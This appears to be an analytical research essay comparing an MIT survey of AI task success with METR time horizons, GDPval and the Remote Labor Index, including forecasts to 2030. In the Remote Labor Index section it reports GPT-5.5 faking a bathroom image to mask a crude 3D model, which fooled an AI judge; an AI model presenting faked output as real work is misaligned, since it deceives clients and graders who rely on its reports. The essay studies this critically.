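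The middle 80 percent of reported durations run from half an hour to 25 hours. If their logarithms follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 0.66 in base-10 logarithms. The fitted slope of −0.27 then implies these true slopes:

| Median error in durations | True slope |
|---|---|
| None | −0.27 |
| 1.5 times | −0.32 |
| 2 times | −0.49 |
| 2.4 times | about −1 |

A median error of about 2.4 times would therefore be enough to explain the gap between −0.27 and −1.08. METR's own estimates show that a median error of about two times is realistic, since 80 percent of them fall within a factor of four of the true task length. With errors of that size, the survey's true slope would be near −0.5, still only half as steep as the refit. Participants may have made larger errors than METR's researchers, who designed the tasks they were estimating.

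Other survey results give mixed evidence on whether errors in the time estimates flattened the curve. The slope flattened to −0.17 when Mertens and colleagues adjusted for differences between occupations. Errors would have this effect because the adjustment removes real differences in task length between occupations but leaves the errors in. However, participants who failed one attention check had the same slope, −0.27, as those who passed every check. If careless estimates were the main problem, the less attentive group should have had a flatter curve, though careful people can also misjudge how long a big project takes.

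The same errors distort METR's curve less, because its tasks take people anywhere from seconds to 30 hours. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in those times, the confidence intervals for models' time horizons widened by only 14 percent.

### A week's work in 700 words

Even an accurate time estimate can cover more work than the model did. In one of the survey's examples, a training specialist at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees has to design a nine-month program that prepares junior staff for leadership. The budget is $150,000, and the design must cover selection, coaching, job rotations and ways to measure success. The participant estimated that this would take one week, but the model had to answer in at most 700 words.

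A specialist who spent a week on this would presumably talk to managers, work through the shift schedules and revise several drafts. The example requires only a description of the program and how to evaluate it. In another example, the task is to outline a 30-minute tutoring session. The participant estimated 30 minutes, which is the length of the session itself, although the model only had to plan it.

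Mertens and colleagues say the word limit may have biased the results in the other direction. If long tasks need long answers, the limit would lower grades on those tasks and make the slope steeper. They also note that most answers were well under the limit.

But the limit could flatten the slope if it makes long tasks smaller. A model that writes only a few hundred words has about as many chances to make a mistake on a week-long task as on a half-hour one. This is an inference from the survey's design, and the survey did not test it.

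This effect alone could turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27 only if the model's work grew with the fourth root of the reported duration. A 25-hour task would then involve about 2.7 times as much work as a half-hour task, instead of 50 times as much. That is possible when both answers must fit on a page or two. A weaker effect combined with errors in the durations could produce the same change, for example if the errors halved the slope and the model's work grew with the square root of the reported duration.

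The MIT study's explanation, that dependent steps grow much more slowly than duration, has the same mathematical form. The study attributes this slower growth to the work itself, but the word limit could also produce it.

### Exact tests and human judgment

Mertens and colleagues think the main reason for the gap may be that the two studies used different kinds of tasks. Many of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug or implementing a known algorithm, have a definite solution, while most of the survey's do not.

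The field of work alone can't explain the difference. In the July version, computer and mathematical jobs, the family closest to METR's tasks, had a slope of −0.29, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.41 to −0.17. The intervals for all 22 job families excluded −1.08. The form of the tasks and the way they were scored are therefore likelier causes.

METR has little evidence about slopes outside software. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, math contests and software. But the paper's slope estimates were rough and covered only fields with at least two benchmarks.

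Scoring could matter, though this is also an inference. An automatic test may reject a whole program for one fault, while a person may accept a plan with a weak paragraph. A grader can also recalculate a restaurant bill in a few minutes but can't find out whether a leadership program would work. If graders miss more faults in longer tasks, the success rates on those tasks are too high and the curve is too flat.

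Human judgment can be stricter than software. METR reports that AI agents' scores drop substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of using an algorithm. But that result concerns the level of success, and the same drop at every task length would leave the slope unchanged.

Random inconsistency between graders is a less likely explanation. If a share *e* of pass-or-fail grades is wrong at random, the slope at success rates near 50 percent shrinks to 1 − 2*e* times its true size. Shrinking it to a quarter would require 37.5 percent of the grades to be wrong, compared with 50 percent if graders tossed a coin.

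### Why a flat curve makes doubling times fragile

The slope also affects how fast progress appears to be. In the July equation for frontier models, each tenfold increase in task duration lowers the log-odds of success by 0.308, so a doubling lowers them by 0.308 × log₁₀(2), or 0.093. Each year of progress raises them by 0.411. Models therefore make up for a doubling in 0.093 / 0.411 = 0.226 years, which is the 2.7 months that the authors published. In general,

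doubling time in years = log₁₀(2) × size of the slope / yearly gain in log-odds

A flatter curve gives a shorter doubling time, even if success rates rise no faster. Horizons in the survey double faster than in METR's trend since 2023, where they double every 4.3 months. But with the same yearly gain and a slope of −1.08, the survey's doubling time would be 9.5 months.

Mertens and colleagues warn about this themselves and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. The two measures can give opposite results. The doubling time is shorter for superior-quality answers, at only 1.6 months, than for minimally sufficient ones, but the failure rate takes longer to halve, at 3.2 to 4.5 years compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years.

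The MIT equation also assumes a constant doubling time. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's steady exponential growth follows almost automatically from fitting logistic curves. This objection applies more to the MIT equation, because METR estimates each model's horizon separately and could have found an uneven trend. But when Mertens and colleagues fitted each quarter separately, the results stayed reasonably close to the straight line.

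A flat curve also makes time horizons unstable. The two versions of the MIT paper imply very different 50 percent horizons for the frontier models of spring 2024:

| Source | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| April version, abstract | 3–4 hours |
| April version, label on the projection chart | 9 hours |
| April version, equation for frontier models | about 12 hours |
| July version, equation for frontier models | about 20 hours |

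The last two figures, converted from minutes, are the durations at which the equations give a probability of 50% on April 1, 2024. By mid-May, the July equation gives about 30 hours for that duration.

These large differences in horizon correspond to small differences in success rate. On the July curve, the success rate is only about six percentage points higher at three and a half hours than at 20 hours. At METR's steeper slope of −1.08, the same six-point difference would change the horizon by a factor of 1.7 instead of almost six.

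The pass mark matters even more. In the April version, Mertens and colleagues reported that requiring a grade of 8 instead of 7 cut the horizon from about three hours to nine minutes. That is within the 8 to 15 minutes Kwa and colleagues had estimated for models of the same period, so the large gap between the two studies' horizons disappears with the stricter pass mark.

### How long a task takes to go from failure to success

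In both groups' equations, the length of a given task stays the same as models improve, so how quickly AI goes from failing at it to succeeding depends only on the yearly gain in log-odds. A success rate of 10 percent has log-odds of −2.197, and 90 percent has log-odds of +2.197. The time from one to the other is therefore

years from 10 to 90 percent = 4.39 / yearly gain in log-odds

METR does not publish a yearly gain, but rearranging the doubling-time formula gives one. The table uses the seven-month doubling time from the 2025 paper and the 3.6-month one that Faisal reported for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Neither team published these calculations.

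| | Slope | Doubling time | Yearly gain | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, frontier models | −0.31 | 2.7 months | 0.41 | 10.7 |
| METR, MIT's refit | −1.08 | 3.6 months | 1.08 | 4.1 |
| METR, typical single model | −2 | 3.6 months | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| METR, typical single model, older trend | −2 | 6.8 months | 1.06 | 4.1 |

The MIT data has the shortest doubling time but by far the slowest change for any given task. For METR, the single-model slope is the better guide, because the calculation tracks one task across successive models. At the recent pace, AI would go from usually failing at a task to usually succeeding in about two years, which is fast for anyone who needs to retrain, but not sudden.

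The 11 years for the MIT data are partly hypothetical, because hardly any of the survey's tasks started near 10 percent. According to the July equation, nearly all had success rates between 44 and 67 percent in spring 2024. A task of median length started at about 57 percent and would reach 90 percent in a little under five years.

All these figures are also averages, and a single task can change much faster, as METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

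Errors in the task durations would hardly affect the MIT estimate of the yearly gain, because old and new models answered tasks of similar lengths. Even if the survey's true slope were −1, its yearly gain would be about 0.41. The evidence that average success rises gradually over time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it falls gently with task length. A steeper true slope would mainly change which workers AI affects first, since the gap in timing between people with short tasks and people with long ones would be wider.

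### One set of tasks, scored both ways

Researchers could test these explanations by applying both methods to the same tasks. Models would do each task twice, once with a 700-word limit and once with tools and no word limit. Automatic tests and experienced workers would both score the results. Researchers would also time people doing the tasks, after others had estimated how long the tasks would take.

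Each explanation predicts a different result:

- If human grading flattens the curve, the slope will be shallower when workers score the results than when software does.
- If errors in the durations flatten it, the slope will get steeper when measured times replace the estimates.
- If the word limit flattens it, the slope will get steeper when models can write as much as they need.
- If the survey's tasks keep a shallow slope under all these conditions, the difference probably lies in the work itself, as Mertens and colleagues suggest.

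The restaurant bill and the hotel roster would suit such a test, because software can check the totals and a worker can judge whether the result is usable. METR's November update is a step toward such a test, because its researchers scored one of the open-ended tasks themselves, according to Newsroom America. But such tasks differ from METR's software tasks in both the work and the scoring, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

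The easiest part would be to time people on tasks from the MIT survey, because the grades already exist. The survey's slope has a standard error of 0.017 with 60,845 grades. Standard errors usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, so about 350 examples with five grades each would give a standard error of 0.1, or 0.2 if the true durations vary half as much as the estimates. Either would be small enough to distinguish a slope of −0.27 from one of −1.08. At the survey's average of 10.6 hours per example, the work would take people about 3,700 hours, roughly one and a half times what Kwa and colleagues recorded.

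A rougher check would need no new data, because participants also reported how often they do each task. Multiplying each task's frequency by its duration and adding up all the tasks in an occupation should give about a normal working day, a constraint that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use in their estimates. If the total came to 30 hours a day, the durations would be too long. This check could show whether participants systematically overestimated the length of the long tasks, but it would not detect random errors that cancel out.

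## What an acceptable grade shows about real work

Every point on the MIT curve is based on participants' judgments of whether a manager would use an answer without edits. Mertens and colleagues call a grade of 7 or more their "baseline measure of potential task automation". Skeptics object that an employer needs more than an acceptable answer before it can leave a task to AI.

*Rising Tides May Not Lift All Boats*, a blog post about the April version, argues that a legal brief or an engineering calculation rated "minimally sufficient" isn't ready for use if somebody has to verify it, because checking it takes up the time that AI saved. The blogger drafted the post with help from AI chatbots.

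The 60 percent measures how often a check would find nothing to fix, not how often an employer could do without the check. Many answers earned an 8 or a 9, but a stricter pass mark doesn't answer the objection, because somebody had to read an answer before giving it even a 9. The MIT team did write in April that widespread automation of work with little tolerance for errors "may still be some distance away", as Bove reported.

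### No human answers to compare with

AI models wrote every answer that the participants graded, so nobody knows how answers by people would have scored. There is no reason to assume they would have scored 100 percent.

The models' pass rate doesn't show how they compare with workers, because workers didn't answer the same questions under the same conditions. If 65 percent of workers' answers had passed, the models would be nearly level with them, but if 95 percent had passed, the models would fail eight times as often. Grade 8 on the scale stands for the quality of an average worker, but that doesn't settle the comparison, because participants had to judge that quality from memory and may remember their colleagues' work as better or worse than it is.

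The missing comparison also affects the forecast of 88 to 97 percent by 2030, which assumes that a perfect worker would score 100. If participants reject one good answer in ten because of taste or a misreading, a perfect worker would score 90. No model could then score 97, and 88 would be nearly perfect.

Timing people on the survey's tasks, as proposed earlier to check the durations, would also produce human answers. Survey participants could then grade those answers mixed in with the models' answers, without knowing which were which.

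### What could make 60 percent too high

The models in the survey did not have to search for information, which makes up a lot of real work. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they could not represent tasks that depend on opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. They respond in part that participants confirmed each situation was realistic and representative. This shows that the situation could come up at work, but not that a worker would be given the details already written up.

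For example, the hotel roster that the study presents as a good answer fills the shifts with invented employees called Mia, Emma and Leo. A real manager would have to put in the actual staff and find out who can't work on Saturday, so the roster is usable without edits only in the survey.

Two other tests suggest that AI does worse when information is missing or scattered. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of professional tasks built by OpenAI researchers. In one experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Surge AI created GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on documents such as loan agreements and wiring schematics. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7 percent on it, compared with 94.6 percent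 on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions.

Having a language model write the questions may also have made them easier. The researchers asked GPT-5 to lay out each situation clearly, with numbers or bullet points if there were several conditions, which would make the questions easier to follow than a manager's hurried email. But questions written by people can be clear too. Professionals wrote the GDPval tasks, and the experts who graded them rated 89 percent as well specified.

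GPT-4 selected the survey's tasks under instructions to consider technology expected within the next 12 to 24 months. The post *Rising Tides May Not Lift All Boats* concludes that part of the dataset therefore reflects GPT-4's guesses about the future. The objection is weak because the instruction affected only which tasks entered the survey. Existing models wrote the answers, and any task still beyond them would have lowered the success rate.

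Errors that participants missed are a more serious problem, because mistakes hidden in a polished answer only push the success rate up. Mertens and colleagues say that judging only the finished answer may add noise but is unlikely to bias their estimates much. That would be right if participants wrongly rejected about as many answers as they wrongly accepted.

If participants accepted every good answer but also a quarter of the bad ones, the 40 percent of answers they rejected would be only three-quarters of the bad answers. The true failure rate would be 0.40 / 0.75, or 53 percent, and the true success rate 47 percent. With the same error, the projected failure rate of 3 to 12 percent in 2030 would be corrected to 4 to 16 percent.

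The quarter is an invented figure, because the study did not measure how many errors participants missed. Almost every answer was graded by only one person, so no one can calculate how often two participants would agree. But professionals do miss such errors. Bove mentions two Deloitte reports for government clients that were full of fabrications, and a law firm that apologized for AI-invented citations in a bankruptcy filing.

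Participants may also have guessed that AI wrote the answers. The blog post says this is likely because Prolific advertises its services to AI developers, and five tidy answers in a row would be a strong hint. It's unclear which way this would bias the grades, since some people grade AI more harshly and others more leniently.

### What could make it too low

The biggest reason the 60 percent figure might understate what AI can do is that it includes results from older and smaller models. The study's figures for frontier models correct for this, but only up to August 2025.

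In the MIT survey, every model got the same instructions, which included writing the whole answer in HTML, the code used for web pages. This was a good way to compare models but not to find out how well AI can do the work. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points just by telling it to check its work thoroughly and giving it some formatting rules. Many of the faults this fixed were in the layout of documents and slides, so better instructions might have helped less in the MIT survey, where the answers were text.

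The models had no tools either. With the restaurant bill, a model that could run code might still have misread the discount, but it could have checked that the three bills added up to the right total for the table. Mertens and colleagues do not estimate how much the lack of tools mattered.

The researchers say the 700-word limit seldom mattered because most answers were well under it. But models were also instructed to write less if possible, so short answers may just reflect that instruction. The researchers had also asked GPT-5 for situations that could need up to three pages to answer well, which is usually more than 700 words. One would expect such a limit to produce answers like the one that mentioned a reference guide and a quiz without writing either.

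Better models, instructions and tools can remove most of the factors that lower the success rate, but the rate would still be inflated because the survey left out parts of the job and participants overlooked some errors. The 60 percent figure therefore probably underestimates how often current AI can write an acceptable answer to such questions, and overestimates how often it could do the underlying work unattended.

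### GDPval compares AI with experienced professionals

Mertens and colleagues call GDPval the closest comparison to their study. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. About two-thirds of the tasks in the published subset come with files the AI has to use, and the result is typically a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

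OpenAI had experts in each occupation grade work on the 220 tasks in that subset. Each expert saw the request, the files, and unlabeled work by a model and a human professional, then ranked the two. The first review of a task took 109 minutes on average. For each task, the researchers ran each model three times and had three experts grade each result.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from 2025. Experts rated 47.6 percent of its work as good as the professional's or better. The win rate was 39.0 percent for GPT-5 and 12.5 percent for GPT-4o.

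GDPval also shows how much the share of work that passes depends on the pass mark. OpenAI asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. They rated about 3 percent of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about 26 percent bad and not fit for use. For 23 percent, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred GPT-5's version. The rest, almost half, was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. GPT-5 lost at most 61 percent of the comparisons, so at most 18 percent of all its work (0.61 × 0.29) was unfit for use. At least 82 percent was usable, although experts preferred GPT-5's work to a professional's less than half the time.

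This is the best outside support for the MIT success rates. Experienced professionals who had the source files and spent much longer on each piece of work still found most of the work usable. However, OpenAI was testing its own model, and "could be used" may be a lower standard than "needs no edits".

Expert graders are also fallible, and any two of them agreed only 71 percent of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that neat layout may have swayed them, because models did better on slides and spreadsheets than on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, since Grok's responses sometimes included its name.

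*GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had a win rate of 70.9 percent against professionals by December 2025. The newest results come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its ratings show which model is ahead but not how often a model matches a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, nine points ahead of the next model. On the usual scale for such ratings, that lead means winning about 51 percent of direct comparisons.

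### The Remote Labor Index tests whole projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects for the Remote Labor Index, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Many involve 3D design, architecture, video or audio, and relatively few are mainly writing.

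The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished project. Three evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best system, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects, and GPT-5 passed 1.7 percent. Many failures were obvious. About 46 percent of what the AI systems delivered was of poor quality, 36 percent was incomplete and 18 percent had corrupted files, with some work counted in more than one category. One video was eight seconds long instead of eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

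The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 3 percent of the projects at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex. The evaluators also knew which version was the freelancer's, and this could have made them harder on the AI.

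Scores have risen quickly since then. In the July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these automation rates:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put Fable 5 at 16.1 percent rather than 15.8 percent, a difference of less than one project. Chance adds more uncertainty than that, because with 240 projects the 95 percent confidence interval around 15.8 percent runs from about 11 to 20 percent.

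Some of the improvement comes from how the researchers ran the three newest models. Each had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticized drafts until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The researchers did not report how much of the improvement came from these changes.

The researchers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge reported a success rate of 17.9 percent for GPT-5.5, compared with 6.25 percent from human evaluators, and 18.8 percent for Opus 4.8, compared with 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this.

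The AI judge of 3D files was accurate on average for older models but scored newer ones far too highly. The MIT study could have a similar problem, although people reading text answers are in a different position from an AI judging 3D files. If newer models' errors also became harder for the human participants to notice, the survey would overstate progress as well as the current success rate.

The Remote Labor Index does offer some support for the MIT team's shallow curve, in which success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Its success rates rose slightly with project length. AI still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but it can finish some long ones in minutes. This evidence is rough because AI succeeded on so few projects, and GDPval points the other way, with win rates highest on tasks under two hours and falling steadily beyond that.

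### Why one model gets three different scores

All three studies tested GPT-5, so differences between models can't explain the gap between the studies' results. The MIT percentage below is calculated from the July equation for frontier models released at the same time as GPT-5.

| | MIT survey | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Text answers to short written situations | Documents, spreadsheets, slides and other files | Whole freelance projects, many of them visual |
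| Median human time | 2.75 hours | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| What counts as success | A manager would use it without edits | An expert prefers it to a professional's work | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
| GPT-5 | About 67% on seven-hour tasks | 39% | 1.7% |

Task length explains very little of the gap. For an 11.5-hour task, the MIT equation still gives 65 percent.

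The grading standard explains much of the difference between the MIT survey's results and GDPval's. GPT-5 scored 39 percent on GDPval when its work had to beat an experienced professional's, but at least 82 percent when its work only had to be usable.

The kind of work matters most for the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 39 to 71 percent on GDPval, but only from 1.7 to 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The models had become much better at producing office documents, but not much better at video or architecture.

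Failures also compound across the parts of a project. If a project has five parts and an AI does each one acceptably 60 percent of the time, all five will be acceptable only 8 percent of the time (0.6^5), assuming the failures are independent. At 90 percent per part, the figure is 59 percent. An AI can therefore have a high success rate on separate tasks but a low one on complete projects, and the project rate can rise quickly once the task rate is high.

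Each of these scores also depends on which work the researchers chose, so none of them is the share of all work that AI can do. The MIT team kept only tasks that a language model could help with. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), by contrast, built its test from demanding fields such as chip design and materials science, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 percent on it in November.

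### Testing work that nobody supervises

A fair test of unattended work would give AI what a new employee gets: a request from a real manager or client, access to the files and software, and colleagues to ask. All three studies left out interaction with other people. GDPval also has no tasks that need a company's own software or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index has no tutoring or project management. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not mean AI could take over a digital profession from end to end.

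People would have to do the same assignments under the same conditions. Graders should not know whose work they are judging, and they would need to open the files and have time to check them. Researchers could plant errors in some of the work to see how many the graders miss, and have two people grade each piece independently.

The test would also have to record how much harm the failures would do, because an average success rate counts a dangerous error the same as a missing paragraph in a report. On GDPval, about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing work was catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is up to 1.8 percent of everything it produced, so a firm that ran 1,000 such tasks without supervision could expect up to 18 catastrophic results.

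Finally, it matters whether the AI reports its own failures. Suppose one system succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and flags every failure, while another succeeds on 95 percent and flags none. Out of 100 tasks, the first leaves ten for a person to do. The second produces five bad results, and a person has to check all 100 to find them.

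## Whether the trend will hold until 2030

Even if the survey's grades mean what Mertens and colleagues take them to mean, their forecast depends on frontier models continuing to gain 0.411 in log-odds of success every year, the pace of models released up to August 2025. Since then, developers have begun to use AI heavily to build its successors, and there is evidence that progress has sped up, whereas Mertens and colleagues expected it to slow down.

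### The projection by hand

The forecast takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The July version gives three starting points for the spring of 2024, which are the success rates on the shortest, median and longest tasks in the survey. "Shortest" and "longest" here mean the 1st and 99th percentiles of task duration. For each later date,

log-odds = log-odds in April 2024 + 0.411 × years since April 2024

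| | Longest tasks | Median task | Shortest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task duration | about 120 hours | 2.75 hours | 6 minutes |
| Success rate, April 2024 | 44.0% | 56.6% | 67.0% |
| Log-odds, April 2024 | −0.24 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Log-odds, January 2029 | 1.71 | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| **Success rate, January 2029** | **85%** | **90%** | **93%** |
| Log-odds, January 2030 | 2.12 | 2.63 | 3.07 |
| **Success rate, January 2030** | **89%** | **93%** | **96%** |

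The published range for 2030 is 88 to 97 percent, one point wider at each end.

Both versions of the study project success rates close to 90 percent in 2029 for tasks of a few hours, so the change from "by 2029" in April to "by 2030" in July was not a delay. In April, Mertens and colleagues projected 80 to 95 percent for the middle 90 percent of task durations. The July range covers all but the most extreme 2 percent. Including more very long tasks should have lowered the bottom of the range, but the July equation puts it higher, at 85 percent at the start of 2029.

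A near-perfect success rate of 99 percent is much further off. It has log-odds of 4.60, so the median task has to gain 4.33 from its starting point of 0.27. At 0.411 a year, that would take ten and a half years, until the autumn of 2034. At the same rate, the median task would reach 80 percent at the end of 2026, 90 percent at the end of 2028 and 95 percent in the autumn of 2030.

### Six quarters of data

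The yearly gain is based on models that were at the frontier between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. January 2030 is more than four years after the end of that period, which is almost three times the period's length.

The gain has a standard error of 0.020, which would put the median task between about 92 and 95 percent at the start of 2030. This range accounts only for chance in which participants graded the answers. The trend also depends on the frontier group, which contains just 20 different models. If a few of the early ones were unusually weak for their time, or a few of the late ones unusually strong, the estimated trend would be too steep however many people graded them.

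The period also includes a important change in how AI companies build models: in 2024 they began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures of AI ability, checking how well each trend predicted results not used to fit it. On three of the measures, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

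The MIT study's frontier group has no reasoning model until DeepSeek-R1 enters it in the first quarter of 2025. A single line through all six quarters therefore mixes the two kinds of progress that Epoch AI separated, which could bias the forecast in either direction. If a third of the gain over the six quarters was a one-time jump, the continuing gain is 0.274 a year, and the median task reaches about 89 percent at the start of 2030 instead of 93. If reasoning models improve faster than their predecessors did, the line is too flat and 93 percent is too low. The study's separate fits for each quarter stayed fairly close to the line, but six points are too few to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

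### The untested end of the curve

By the end of the data, frontier models had a fitted success rate of about 79 percent on five-minute tasks and lower rates on longer ones. Nearly all the success rates in the forecast are higher than that, so it extrapolates both the trend over time and the logistic curve, whose shape nobody has checked at those rates. Mertens and colleagues warn that curves that fit the existing data equally well could give materially different dates.

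They tried one alternative, the complementary log-log curve, and report similar projections. On this curve the quantity that shrinks by a constant proportion each year is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the success rate. A rough version can be worked out by making it agree with the logistic curve at both ends of the data, 56.6 percent for the median task in April 2024 and 70.8 percent in October 2025:

| Median task | Logistic curve | Complementary log-log curve |
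|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 93% | 92% |
| Reaches 99% | autumn 2034 | spring 2036 |

These two curves give nearly the same projection for 2030, and their dates for reaching 99 percent differ by a year and a half. But both approach 100 percent, and neither allows for participants who reject some good answers.

Another objection is that growth may not stay exponential. The MIT equation produces an S-shaped path for success rates, but it also implies that the length of task a model can do at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months indefinitely. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue that METR's measurements, which others read as exponential growth, also fit an S-shaped curve, on which growth eventually slows. The two kinds of curve are almost impossible to tell apart early on.

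If they are right about AI in general, the MIT forecast is too high, because the yearly gain and the doubling time describe the same trend. If the doubling time rose from 2.7 months to 5.4, the yearly gain would fall by half. METR's later results don't show such a slowdown yet. The 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported in November amounts to tenfold growth a year, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons* gave in early 2026. The forum post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which leaves another year for the slowdown to appear. It expected this because companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its scores. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of total computing power, it can't keep growing faster than the total.

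### Why the authors expect a slowdown

Mertens and colleagues call their forecast an upper bound because of the cost of computing power, the pace of algorithmic progress and the physical limits of hardware.

The computing power used to train frontier models has already grown by several orders of magnitude. That growth may have to continue for success rates to keep rising steadily each year, because each tenfold increase in computing power has tended to bring roughly the same improvement as the last. At unchanged prices, a company that spent $1 billion training one model would have to spend $1 trillion to train a later one with a thousand times the computing power.

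Better hardware and better algorithms both reduce that cost. If chips became ten times cheaper to run, the thousandfold increase would cost $100 billion. If better algorithms then got the same result with a tenth of the computing, it would cost $10 billion. The three reasons therefore matter most together. If hardware and algorithms stop improving, all the growth has to come from spending, which can't grow tenfold every few years for long.

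The authors cite *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, as a sign that algorithmic progress may be slowing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most past efficiency gains to changes whose benefit grows with computing power, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, slower growth in computing power would hold AI back both directly and by shrinking the gains from better algorithms.

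These arguments are serious, but Thompson, the MIT study's senior author, co-wrote four of the five works the study cites in support of a slowdown. The study also doesn't say when any of the limits would take effect, so it isn't clear whether to expect a slowdown before 2030 or after.

Money for more computing power, at least, was not yet running short in 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. The total grew faster because Anthropic made up more of it, not because any one company was speeding up. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

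Progress could also slow because people decide to slow it. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. The MIT equation does not account for such a decision.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The best evidence against a slowdown is METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, published on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test results, computing power and the use of AI.

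The MIT trend comes from almost exactly that earlier period. METR's "historical rate" and the 0.411 therefore describe AI progress on different tasks over nearly the same period, and METR found that progress was faster afterward.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

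A doubling on such an index has a direct meaning in log-odds. Epoch AI describes the usual method for its own mathematics index, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The log-odds of success are then *a* × (ability − difficulty), where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability grows twice as fast, the log-odds on every question rise twice as fast. If the same acceleration applied to the MIT survey, the yearly gain would rise from 0.411 to 0.822.

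It is uncertain whether METR's finding applies to the MIT trend. The finding concerns tasks that software or a language model can grade, while most of the survey's tasks have no single right answer. It also covers only Anthropic's models. When models from all developers are included, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4, which may be the better figure for the MIT trend, since the survey's frontier models came from six developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making the recent rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

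Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and that the acceleration is visible mainly in models Anthropic has not released. Based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. A survey like MIT's, which can only grade released models, would therefore show an acceleration late.

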